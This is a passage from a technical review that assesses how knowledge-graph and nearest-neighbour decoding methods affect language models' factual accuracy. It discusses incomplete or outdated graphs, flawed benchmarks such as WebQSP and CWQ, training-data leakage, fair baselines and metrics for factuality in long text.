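| WebQSP | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| CWQ | GPT-3.5 | 54.1 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
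| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

With the damaged graph, ToG did worse than the same model with no graph in four of the six rows and tied in another. Only Claude Opus 4.8 on CWQ still clearly benefited from the graph. A graph that lacks 40% of the needed facts can therefore be worse than no graph, even for a strong model that can ignore it.

XoG beat the model alone in every comparison, but with the damaged graph its lead was only 1.6 to 6.0 points. El Khatib and Difallah's statement that models without a graph fall "well below" XoG is true for the full graph but hardly for GPT-3.5 with the damaged one. Much of XoG's result depends on guessing the missing triples. Without that step, GPT-3.5's score on the damaged WebQSP graph fell from 77.6 to 62.0.

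A masked decoder could store such guesses in its trie, but a valid path would then no longer show that the fact came from the graph. Restoring facts from text has a similar problem, because a restored triple can be correct even though no passage supports it. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore separately measures how many restored triples match the deleted ones and how many are strictly supported by their source passages.

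No published study appears to have tested GCR, Decoding on Graphs or ReFactX on a deliberately damaged graph. For masking, the closest evidence is probably from systems that have to follow explicit triples. In *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026), two such systems, ToG and KBQA-o1, lost considerably more accuracy on CWQ when triples were missing than a system that gave the model a soft prompt computed from a whole subgraph. Masking holds the model to the triples even more strictly. For soft reweighting, the closest evidence is the experiment that replaced KID's passages with worse ones, which often lowered its ROUGE-L below that of ordinary decoding.

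### Facts near the answer matter most

Graphs missing the same percentage of triples can be missing different ones. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30% of the triples in each question's graph and varied where they came from. They tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, including four language models that simply read the triples in the prompt.

Removing triples close to the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points and was the most damaging kind of deletion for every system. Random removal lowered it by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Removing triples that touched the question's entity but not the answer lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points, and raised it by 24.1 points for NSM, a trained neural network, presumably because fewer distracting triples remained. Part of the difference may come from the number of deletions, since the test can run out of such triples to remove.

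The four prompted models generally scored highest with complete graphs, between 81.2 and 90.0, though GoG, the best of the other systems, reached 81.7. They were not the most robust, however. Qwen2.5 7B fell by 21.3 points when the triples near the answer were missing. The four models lost an average of 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on those with one. Their average loss was 26.7 points for the smallest graphs and 7.4 for the largest, which fits the coverage argument, because a larger graph is more likely to offer another path. A trie that stores only a few paths around one entity is more like the small graphs.

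### Rejecting only what the graph contradicts

No strict rule can keep every true claim and reject every false one, so a builder can decide which error to accept. Using a mask means accepting the loss of true claims. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026) instead uses a filter that checks proposed answers after the model has written them and lets some false claims through.

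The filter marks each condition in a question as satisfied, violated or unknown. If the question asks for a compound that treats a disease, a matching triple satisfies the condition, and a missing triple leaves it unknown. If the question excludes compounds that cause a certain side effect, a triple that lists the side effect violates the condition, and a missing one leaves it unknown. The filter rejects only candidates that violate a condition or have the wrong type, such as a gene where the question asks for a compound. The type rule is strict and assumes that the graph's type labels are complete.

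Kitzelmann tested this on Hetionet, a biomedical graph, with simulated candidate lists that contained every correct answer plus some wrong ones. The filter raised precision from 0.66 to 0.70 on questions about treatment alone, and from 0.17 to 0.62 on questions that also excluded a side effect. After random deletion of 10% of the relevant triples, precision with the filter was still 0.70 on the treatment questions but fell to 0.53 on the side-effect questions. The missing triples let wrong answers through, which is dangerous if the missing fact is a side effect.

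Recall stayed at 1.0 throughout only because the test's lists start with every correct answer and the filter removes just the candidates that the graph contradicts. Kitzelmann also assumes that every triple in the graph is true, but a false side-effect triple would remove a correct drug.

### Wrong and outdated facts

Researchers have tested wrong facts much less than missing ones. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) reports tests of both in a system that gives a language model a patient's data and a small set of relations from a medical graph. In one group of patients, deleting the relation that decided each question returned accuracy to its baseline. Shuffling the relations, which broke the link between each patient and the right ones, did more harm, pushing accuracy below the 20% expected from guessing.

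The same work shows that the model's output depended on the graph. On 70 test items from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, removing the decisive relation lowered the AUROC (the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one) from 0.860 to 0.714. Keeping the entity names but removing the relations between them returned the AUROC to the baseline, which is a reason to doubt methods that raise the probability of any entity linked to the question. In the validation data, all 85 of the model's attempted citations referred to relations in its packet, and the model never cited the decisive relation after it was removed. This is good evidence that the model was faithful to the graph, but it also means that a false relation in the packet would probably affect the answer.

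Outdated facts are hard to handle because they were once correct. Freebase stopped accepting edits in 2015, so its triple for the British monarch would name Elizabeth II. A mask that allows only this triple after "monarch" forces the model to output the old name, even if the model gives Charles III a probability of 0.90. Li and Song's penalty helps less here than with a missing fact, because a system that treats the old triple as correct counts Charles III as contradicted rather than unsupported and applies the larger penalty.

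Their method can give a triple a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, which adds a penalty proportional to −ln w. A weight of 1 adds no penalty, and a weight of 0.1 adds 2.3 times the chosen scale. Setting the weight sensibly requires dates, but graphs often lack them and some systems discard them, as ReFactX does with qualifiers. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) simulates this fault, among others, by deleting date and time fields from a triple while leaving its main relation in place. The triple still looks complete, and nothing in it indicates that the fact may be out of date.

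## What question-answering scores show about accuracy

Most of the evidence that graph-based decoding makes models more accurate comes from question-answering scores. A score can rise even if no new fact reaches the model. The decoder may put a correct answer into the form the scorer accepts, bring out a fact already stored in the model, or reduce the number of candidate answers. The last two make answers more accurate but don't show that the graph supplied any knowledge. Many of the benchmarks' answer keys are also faulty, and models learned many of the tested facts in training.

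### A list of entities as a baseline

El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, limited a model's answers to a list of entity names. For a question about which teams Lionel Messi has played for, their retriever collects every team that the knowledge base lists for any player. The decoder stores these names in a trie and allows only them, plus a separator so that the model can give several answers. The list gives the model the type and spelling of the answer but doesn't link Messi to any particular team.

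Their main dataset, YAGO-QA, has 19,137 questions about 50 relations. It comes from YAGO, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata. They tested 11 open models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, and every one scored higher with the list. For two of the models, they also tried a single list for all questions, which held 3.6 million entities. These are the F1 scores, averaged over relations:

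| Model | No list | One list of 3.6 million entities | List for the question's relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The large list rules out few plausible wrong answers, so its gain probably comes mostly from the form of the answers. It accounts for 8.3 points of the smaller model's 12.2-point gain, but only 3.5 points of the larger model's 13.7-point gain. Narrowing the list to one relation accounts for the rest.

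Wording matters this much because the scorer accepts only exact matches. Without a list, a model answered that the Washington Square Arch "is made from marble" and got no credit, because the answer key says "Tuckahoe marble". With the list, it wrote the key's exact words. In another case, the list corrected a real error, changing the answer about an Indian television series' language from Punjabi to Hindi. El Hamdani and colleagues don't report how often each kind of change occurred, but they cite an earlier test on legal questions in which looser matching alone raised Mistral 7B's F1 from 7.8% to 60.1%.

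Having fewer candidates can also help a model guess. On KAMEL, a second dataset with more specialised relations, the 70B model's F1 rose from 8.7 to 32.0, and its score for singers' voice types rose from 0 to 45.3. There are only a few common voice types, and a singer's first name often rules out about half of them, so a model could do fairly well without knowing anything else about the singer. But always giving the most common answer for each relation scores only 5.1 on YAGO-QA and 3.4 on KAMEL, so the models must also be using a good deal of stored knowledge.

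Calderon and colleagues similarly found that models do worse when a question asks for a fact in reverse, for example which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. The disadvantage disappears when the models only have to recognise the answer among four options. A trie makes an open question more like multiple choice, so it may help with such facts even if it contains no information about the subject.

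In the running example, a list for the relation "capital" would probably include Sydney and Melbourne, because Wikidata also uses this relation for the capitals of states. The mask would remove only tokens outside the list, leaving Sydney at 0.56 and Canberra at 0.33. A graph that contains (Australia, capital, Canberra) can do better than the list, and the graph's contribution is that improvement.

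Any decoder that uses a knowledge graph to mask tokens also standardises spelling and rules out some candidate answers, so it could score higher than unconstrained decoding even if the graph's facts added nothing. A fairer baseline would restrict decoding to a list of entities for the same relation. The tests of GCR, Decoding on Graphs and ReFactX don't appear to include one.

Putting the list in the prompt worked almost as well as the mask for Llama 3.1 8B, with an F1 of 32.5 against 33.0. It worked much worse for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with an F1 of 4.3 against 14.6. El Hamdani and colleagues say this comparison used a smaller set of questions, but most of the scores for the mask and for free decoding are identical to those for the full dataset, so it is unclear which questions the comparison covers.

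### Correct answers that lose at the final output

Models sometimes come close to the right answer before giving a wrong one. A model computes its logits through a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested whether the first token of the correct answer stands out in the middle layers, and whether it then gets the highest final logit.

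They asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Depending on the model, the expected first token lost in 358 to 426 cases. They called such a failure readable if the correct token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other birthplaces. They used three ways of reading the layers, and a control:

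| Method of reading the middle layers | Share of failures that were readable |
|---|---|
| The model's own output layer, applied early | 23–42% |
| The same, with a fitted correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| A small trained classifier | 27–31% |
| The same classifier, trained on random labels (control) | 10–15% |

The control flags more than a tenth of failures despite having learned nothing about the correct answers, so the trained classifier's lead over it, 14 to 21 percentage points, is the more meaningful figure. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures. The correct answer therefore seems to be present in a substantial minority of failures, but it is hard to tell which ones.

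In a second experiment, they edited the model's final state so that the correct token had as much support as correct answers typically get. The correct token then became the model's top choice in 83–92% of failures, while random edits of the same size almost never worked. In the smallest of five newer Qwen3 models, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the edit worked only 47% of the time. Readable failures were no easier to fix than other failures, and were often harder to fix when the correct token started equally far behind.

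Although the edit uses the correct answer, much as a perfect graph would, only 31–38% of the full answers were correct after it. The edit doesn't steer the later tokens, which is a good reason to prefer a trie that follows whole names over a bonus for the first token. Measuring only first tokens would therefore greatly overstate the gain in accuracy.

Some of the failures were only differences in naming. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 24 of the 358 failures began with the first token of a different accepted name for the answer.

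### Answer keys that are wrong or out of date

WebQSP and CWQ provide much of the evidence for graph methods, and both have serious faults. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand. They judged 52 of 100 sampled WebQSP questions and 148 of 300 sampled CWQ questions to be correct. CWQ was built by making WebQSP's questions more complex, so it inherits many of their faults.

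WebQSP's answer key has several kinds of faults. It gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. It lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the president of Peru "now". Some questions have several right answers, but the key lists only one or two. Others, such as what to do in Atlanta today with kids, have no factual answer. The key's answer to what the Australian dollar is called is "AUD", so an exact-match scorer rejects "Australian dollar".

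Zhang and colleagues were introducing a replacement benchmark, so they had some incentive to find faults, and the WebQSP sample is small enough that the true share of sound questions could easily be ten points higher or lower. Even so, GCR's best Hit score on WebQSP, 92.6, is surprisingly high given the audit. If only 52% of the questions are sound, GCR must have matched the key on faulty questions that make up about 40% of the benchmark. Some of those matches are harmless, since an incomplete key can still contain a correct answer. But GCR searches Freebase, and the keys also come from Freebase. A decoder restricted to Freebase gets credit for naming Humala, while a model that names the current president gets none. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore better evidence of faithfulness to Freebase than of factual accuracy.

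The replacement, KGQAGen-10k, has 10,787 questions that a language model wrote from small sets of Wikidata triples. A program then ran a database query to confirm each answer, and the researchers judged 96% of a sample of 300 correct. They scored systems by exact match and also with a language model that reconsidered any answer the exact match had rejected. These are the accuracy scores on about 1,100 test questions:

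| System | Exact match | With a second look at rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| GCR with GPT-4o | 49.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o with the supporting triples in the prompt | 82.5 | 84.9 |

GCR improves on GPT-4o by 4.8 points under the looser scoring, far less than the 33 points it added to ChatGPT on WebQSP. Switching to the looser scoring raised GPT-4o's score by 8.9 points, almost twice as much as adding the graph did. The last row is a generous upper limit, because the prompt contained exactly the triples the question's author used. Still, it suggests that finding the right facts is a bigger obstacle here than using them.

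### Facts the model learned in training

A graph can't give a model new facts if the model already knows them. WebQSP and CWQ are built on Freebase, which was public for years. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* that models have absorbed much of its content in training. The clearest sign is that strong models can answer Freebase questions without the graph. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o alone scored 90.4% on FreebaseQA, which leaves little room for improvement.

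2WikiMultiHopQA, the benchmark where Decoding on Graphs and ReFactX did best, has the same problem to a lesser degree. In *LastingBench* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.24 on it and GPT-4o scored 0.35 without any supporting text.

Lin and colleagues tested how the date of a model's training data affects its score. They asked three Qwen models, without retrieval, questions about films and sports collected in March 2024. Accuracy on the film questions rose from 24% for the model with data up to June 2023 to 44% for the model with data up to mid-2024. On sports questions about fast-changing facts, it rose from 4% to 27%. The newest model may also be better at recalling what it has stored, but the gain on fast-changing facts is hard to explain without newer data.

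*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) explains that a model can learn the facts behind a question from ordinary web pages without having seen the question. Checks for copied test questions don't detect this.

GCR's path writer was trained on the training sets of WebQSP and CWQ, so its scores may also be inflated if the test questions resemble the training questions. CWQ was first split at random, which often put questions built from the same original in both sets. *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset* (2018) fixed this, and *Follow the Path* (2025) later found only 109 close matches between the two sets, so little leakage remains. The overlap appears greater in WebQuestions, the older dataset from which WebQSP derives. According to a table of earlier results in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), 27.5% of its test questions have a duplicate in the training set, and 57.9% of its test answers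 also occur there.

Further training may improve recall of facts unrelated to the graph. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers makes it give those answers more reliably, without teaching it new facts. GCR was trained differently, but a similar effect could explain part of its large gain from training.

To keep models from answering from memory, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark from research papers published after the models' training data ended. Four models without retrieval still scored between 23% and 44%. Qwen2.5 72B got about 20% of the simplest questions right, so using new facts makes guessing harder but doesn't rule it out. None of the systems Lin and colleagues compared changes the next-token distribution.

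### Help that users would not provide

Benchmarks also make the task easier before decoding begins. WebQSP pairs every question with a formal database query that names the entity the question is about. Tests of graph methods often start from that entity, which removes the risk of choosing the wrong one, but ReFactX is not given the entity.

Finding the entity a question refers to is hard in practice. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) identifies entity linking and choosing the relation as the service's two big problem areas. For example, the query "Who won Paris" could refer to a tennis tournament or a cycling race. If a system answered 90% of questions correctly when given the right entity, and its linker found that entity 85% of the time, its overall accuracy would be about 77%, not counting correct guesses made from the wrong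 entity.

El Hamdani and colleagues supply their retriever with the relation each question came from, instead of the entity. A real system would have to infer the relation. Other researchers remove questions that the graph can't answer. Li and colleagues did this for Decoding on Graphs, and *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) kept only CWQ questions with complete paths. Both choices make sense for studying reasoning, but the scores then measure performance on an easier task than the one a user would set.

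### A fair test

A fair test of a decoding method compares two runs that use the same model, prompt, facts, number of beams and scorer, and differ only in whether the knowledge signal is on.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) shows that a difference in instructions can hide the benefit of added facts. The study compared six models with and without graph facts in the prompt, on 125 questions. Adding the facts initially appeared to lower F1 by 0.08 on three-hop questions and 0.34 on four-hop ones, a finding Canedo later retracted. Only the prompts with facts had told the model to use nothing but those facts, and that instruction alone cut F1 from 0.299 to 0.035 when the prompt contained no facts. With the same instruction in both runs, adding the facts raised F1 by 0.27 on three-hop questions. It also raised F1 by 0.15 on four-hop questions,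 but that gain could be chance because there were only 12 of them.

The scorer can cause the same kind of error. One of Canedo's prompts required a line beginning "Answer:", and the other allowed free text. Changing how the scorer read free text reversed which prompt scored higher, and the difference was statistically significant in both cases. A mask changes the form of an answer at least as much as a prompt does, so a fair scorer has to accept aliases, different date formats and full sentences both with and without the mask. It should also count refusals separately, because GRAD removed many of the Qwen models' wrong answers by making them decline to answer.

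The most informative questions are those the model gets wrong without help. Canedo also gave models a graph that belonged to a different question. F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they couldn't. The models were answering from memory, so their overall score of 0.231 doesn't show that they could work around a useless graph.

Selecting these questions after a single failure can credit the method with answers the model would have gotten right anyway. Suppose a model samples its answers and gives the correct one, Canberra, 30% of the time. It will fail a first attempt 70% of the time, but a second attempt without help will still be right 30% of the time. The model would fail such a question ten times in a row only 3% of the time, so repeated attempts make a much better filter. The run without the signal also needs fresh samples on the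 selected questions.

Testing a method only on questions the model gets wrong can't show whether the method does harm, because those answers can only improve. A second test should cover the questions the model gets right. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If a method fixes 120 of the 400 wrong answers and breaks 60 of the correct ones, it repairs 30% of failures but raises accuracy by only six points. ReFactX's losses on Mintaka show that breaking correct answers is a real risk.

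Several versions of the decoder would then separate the sources of a gain. All of them would use the same prompt, without the graph's facts:

| What the decoder allows | What a gain over the row above mostly reflects |
|---|---|
| Any text | – |
| Any entity in the knowledge base | Answers in the expected form |
| Any entity that fits the question's relation | Fewer candidates |
| Only triples about the question's subject, followed by an answer | Facts from the graph |

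The last version must let the model choose the relation. If the retriever received both the subject and the relation, it could look up the answer directly, and the language model would contribute nothing. This version should also be run with another question's triples as a control, and it would be useful to run it with entity names replaced by meaningless labels. In *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025), replacing the names raised one model's score for how closely its replies followed the supplied graph from 85.2 to 91.2.

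These versions test whether the decoder can supply facts the model lacks. Testing whether the decoder uses facts better than the model does by reading them requires the same facts in the prompt in both runs. Li and colleagues came closest to this when they tested Decoding on Graphs with and without the mask, and the mask added 0.5 to 3.4 points. They did not report separate results for questions the models failed unaided.

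The test also has to be large enough to detect small effects. Canedo used 48 questions that the models had failed without facts to check whether irrelevant triples mattered. The estimated effect was 0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.066. A sample of that size could easily miss an effect of two or three points, which is about what the mask added for Li and colleagues. The questions also need checking. About two-thirds of Canedo's came from LC-QuAD 2.0, and Zhang and colleagues sampled 60 questions from LC-QuAD's two versions and judged only 38% of them correct.

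## Accuracy in longer text

A question-answering test usually checks one name or date, but a biography or an explanation makes dozens of claims. In tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4's biographies contained 61 atomic facts on average. If each fact had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about one biography in 23 would be free of errors. Injected knowledge could therefore help a lot in longer text, but it is harder to apply there and its effect is harder to measure.

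### Why free text is harder than a short answer

Suppose a graph holds the triples (Australia, capital, Canberra) and (Canberra, founded, 1913), and a model writes this invented sentence:

> Although Sydney is better known, Australia's government sits in Canberra, where Parliament moved from Melbourne in 1913.

Parliament actually moved in 1927. Only five of the 17 words are place names or dates. At most of the other positions, a graph provides no useful information, and favouring an entity could break the grammar.

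The false claim also spans many words. For example, "1913" is correct after "Canberra was founded in" but wrong after "Parliament moved from Melbourne in". A decoder that looks up recently mentioned entities, as *Knowledge Infused Decoding* (KID) does, finds the true triple linking Canberra to 1913 and raises the probability of "1913" after both phrases. This could even cause the error, if the model would otherwise have written the correct year, 1927.

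Paraphrase causes the opposite problem. "Australia's government sits in Canberra" means roughly the same as the first triple, but a trie that stores "Australia → capital → Canberra" has no branch that begins "Australia's government". A mask would block the sentence, and a soft method that follows exact sequences would not make it more likely. Graph-constrained reasoning, Decoding on Graphs and ReFactX avoid this by applying the mask only to the facts, so the model can still misstate them in the prose that follows.

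Errors in long answers also tend to cluster in short spans, according to *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding unsupported tokens in answers based on retrieved documents. This clustering favours methods that intervene rarely, such as SFAD, over methods that intervene at every token.

### Scoring unfinished text with a classifier

A trained classifier can recognise a fact in many wordings. *KCTS*, from 2023, uses one to steer a model towards a supplied passage. The classifier f estimates the probability that the passage k supports a text. For each candidate token v, the decoder multiplies the model's probability by the classifier's score for the text so far, y, with v added:

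score(v) = P(v) × f(y + v, k)

This is the bonus rule with ln f as the bonus.

The classifier has to judge a sentence before it is complete. An earlier method, FUDGE, trained its classifier on unsupported texts cut off at random points and labelled every piece unsupported, even if it ended before the error. Another, NADO, gave every token the label of the whole text. *KCTS* instead labels tokens as supported up to the first error and unsupported from there on. In the example, "Parliament moved from Melbourne in" would be labelled supported and "1913" unsupported.

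The classifier is trained on automatically generated errors. Some examples pair a reply with the wrong passage, which makes every token unsupported. In others, a language model finishes a truncated reply using the wrong passage, so only the ending is unsupported. The classifier adds 0.21% to the model's weights, and users can switch it off.

Knowledge Weighted Decoding (KWD), the simpler of the two decoding methods, uses a classifier to rescore the model's few most probable tokens and picks among them. KCTS looks further ahead by using the same classifier in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows a promising branch of possible continuations, extends it by one token, scores the result, and averages that score into every earlier point on the branch. After a set number of simulations, KCTS outputs the next token that the search visited most often. This should make it less likely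 to choose a token that looks good at first but tends to lead to unsupported text.

The researchers tested both methods on Flan-T5 XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model continued conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia on topics absent from that dataset's training set, and it summarized news articles. An automatic evaluator scored how well the passage supported each reply, how natural the reply sounded, and how consistent each summary was with its article. All scores are out of 100.

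| Method | Replies: support | Replies: naturalness | Summaries: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, unguided | 75.7 | 71.7 | 86.0 |
| FUDGE | 83.5 | 73.7 | 90.6 |
| KWD | 87.9 | 70.3 | 96.6 |
| KCTS | 91.8 | 62.3 | 96.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on the conversations | 95.2 | 76.4 | – |
| ChatGPT | 96.2 | 57.6 | 91.7 |

Both methods clearly improved support and consistency. The tree search beat KWD on conversations but not on summaries, and its replies sounded less natural. Training Flan-T5 XL on the conversation task gave better support than either method and the most natural replies. The reason to use steering is therefore to avoid that training.

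Three people also rated 100 replies for support on a three-point scale. Unguided Flan-T5 XL averaged 1.95, FUDGE 2.19, KCTS 2.37 and ChatGPT 2.62. On 50 summaries, KCTS and ChatGPT scored about the same for support (2.97 and 2.93), but KCTS scored lower for completeness (2.40 against 2.88). Two of the three raters had co-written the paper. Nobody rated KWD.

KCTS takes a lot of computation. For each token it generates, it runs the language model and the classifier once per simulation, so 50 simulations would take 100 passes instead of one. KWD needs one pass of the model and one of the classifier for each candidate token. However, the KCTS search can stop early. When it guided only the first five tokens of a reply and left the rest to ordinary sampling, the support score was still 85.9, which kept well over half of the full gain. The full result matches the score for guiding 32 tokens, so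 the replies were fairly short.

The researchers left out retrieval, so the passages in these tests were always the right ones. They warn that a false passage would probably lead to false text. The experiments therefore show that a classifier can keep short text faithful to a good source, but they did not test what happens with a poor one.

### Nearest-neighbour language models

Another way to handle paraphrase is to look up similar contexts instead of exact sequences. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which does this with stored text. To build the store, a program runs the language model over a collection of documents and saves each token with the vector that the model computes for the text before it.

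During generation, the decoder finds the k stored vectors closest to the vector for the current text, often about a thousand of them. It turns the tokens that followed them into a distribution:

K(v) ∝ Σ exp(−d_i/τ), summed over the neighbours that v followed

Here d_i is the distance to neighbour i, and τ sets how much distance matters. The decoder then applies the mixing rule, often with a weight α of 0.25 on K. After "Parliament moved from Melbourne in", the neighbours might include differently worded accounts of the same move, which would favour "1927". They might also include accounts of another parliament, because neighbours don't have to be about the same subject.

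Researchers first judged kNN-LMs by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested whether lower perplexity also meant better writing. The researchers gave GPT-2 small a store of 117 million Wikipedia tokens, which cut its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They then had the model continue 5,000 Wikipedia extracts for 150 tokens each, with and without the store.

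The continuations did not improve. The overlap between the names in the model's text and those in the original article, the measure closest to factual accuracy, was 0.14 without the store and 0.13 with it. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of texts for grammar, fluency, consistency and logic, and preferred the version without the store 51% of the time. One continuation written with the store described US Route 75 as curving both northeast and northwest as it runs north.

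The researchers found that the store raised the probability of the correct next token only 42% of the time and lowered it the other 58%. Perplexity still fell because the gains were much larger than the losses. With α at 0.25, a correct token that is absent from the retrieved neighbours loses a quarter of its probability, so one token that becomes ten times as likely makes up for eight such losses. A perplexity test measures only the average over a fixed text. When the model generates its own text, slightly worse choices at most tokens can spoil it before it reaches the places where the store would have helped.

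The store also became less useful as the text grew. The neighbours' distribution spread out faster than the model's own, probably because the decoder was searching with the model's own text, which looks less and less like the stored articles. The same could happen to any method that searches with the model's output, including KID.

Newer models have given broadly similar results. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added a store of 610 million tokens to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell for all three, but scores on Natural Questions changed by less than a point and went down for two of them. When the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours, Llama 3's score rose from 23.6 to 46.4, so it still failed about half the time. Other neighbours also raise the probability of wrong answers, and a weight of 0.25 on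 the neighbours is often too small to make the correct answer the most likely.

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found that, with GPT-2 XL, the neighbours gave a lower probability than the model itself to tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store. The gap was widest below 1,000 occurrences, where the correct token was usually missing from the neighbours. Names tend to consist of rarer tokens than the words around them, so the store seems to help least with the words that carry most of the facts, whereas the 2019 work suggested that it would help most with rare patterns, such as facts.

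In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured similarly small gains with a much larger store. Across five question sets, a kNN-LM built on Wikipedia raised the average score of Llama 2 7B from 32.8 to 33.2 and that of Mistral 7B from 32.1 to 32.6. They estimate that a store of 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes. Their alternative is a billion-parameter network trained to imitate the neighbours' distribution, so the decoder can mix in its output without a search. This network raised the same averages to 35.4 and 36.1.

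They also report that it reduces hallucination by up to ten points on HaluEval. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise false statements in existing text, so the result doesn't show that the model writes fewer of them. Work on kNN-LMs still relies on old models. For example, *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), a study of grammar, used two versions of GPT-2.

### How researchers measure long text now

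The usual approach combines atomic-fact precision with a measure of how much the text contains. In the version set out in *FactCorrector* (2026), a text with S supported claims has this recall:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall. VeriScore, a widely used tool, extracts the claims with a language model, finds evidence for each with a search engine, and uses a language model to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

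The choice of K strongly affects the score. Suppose K is 40. A cautious text with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.45 and a final score of 0.60. A longer text with 50 claims, 35 of them supported, scores 0.78 despite having 15 unsupported claims instead of two. For medical advice, the cautious text would surely be better.

This kind of recall also counts any supported claim, however trivial. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares a text with a reference list of facts weighted by importance. On one of its test sets, GPT-4o-mini had the highest combined score despite the lowest precision, because it covered more of the facts. Across the models tested, errors were more often claims that lacked supporting evidence than claims that contradicted the evidence, so the result depends heavily on how complete the source is.

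For graph methods, the most relevant evidence about these measures comes from a simpler task. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, had models turn sets of one to seven triples into a few sentences. They trained two models for the task, T5-large and T5-Gemma2, and gave four others only a prompt with three examples. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences with human-written references. For faithfulness, two other language models judged each text directly against the triples. These are the results on WebNLG17, one of their three test sets:

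| System | BLEU | Faithfulness, DeepSeek as judge | Faithfulness, GLM as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (trained) | 58.6 | 0.878 | 0.925 |
| T5-Gemma2 (trained) | 55.4 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 55.5 | 0.952 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.7 | 0.974 | 0.988 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 52.9 | 0.943 | 0.969 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.9 | 0.956 | 0.983 |

T5-large has the best BLEU score but ranks below every prompted model on faithfulness. BLEU and similar measures correlated strongly with each other, at 0.62 to 0.92, but only weakly with the DeepSeek judge's scores, at 0.06 to 0.36. A graph decoder that raises ROUGE-L, as KID does, could therefore have little effect on faithfulness.

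The judges also tended to miss added details that were not in the source graph. The researchers checked the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra wrote for the same 110 graphs. Ten of T5-large's texts garbled a name or contradicted a triple, and the judges caught nearly all of these errors. Nemotron made no such errors, but nine of its texts added plausible details that were not in the graph, as did three of T5-large's. The judges flagged only one of those twelve additions. When all types of error were counted, the two systems did not differ significantly, although the judges had rated Nemotron much higher.

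The sample is small, and the person who settled disputed cases could see the judges' explanations. Even so, the result matters for decoders that use a graph. A mask stops a model from garbling a name inside a triple, so the remaining errors will often be details that the model adds in the surrounding prose. An automatic judge may well miss these errors. Some added details could also be true, but only checking them against real-world facts would show this.

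The trained models made more errors as the graphs grew. The DeepSeek judge found faithfulness errors in 8% of T5-large's texts for graphs of one or two triples, and in 26% for graphs of four or more. A full biography would need far more than four triples.

### Fewer errors or fewer facts

A model can make fewer errors by writing less, and several studies from 2026 look for a better tradeoff between accuracy and the amount written. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. This raised Qwen3-14B's average VeriScore on five sets of long-form tasks from 67.5 to 73.1. Training it instead to decline when unsure lowered the average to 44.2, because declining scores zero.

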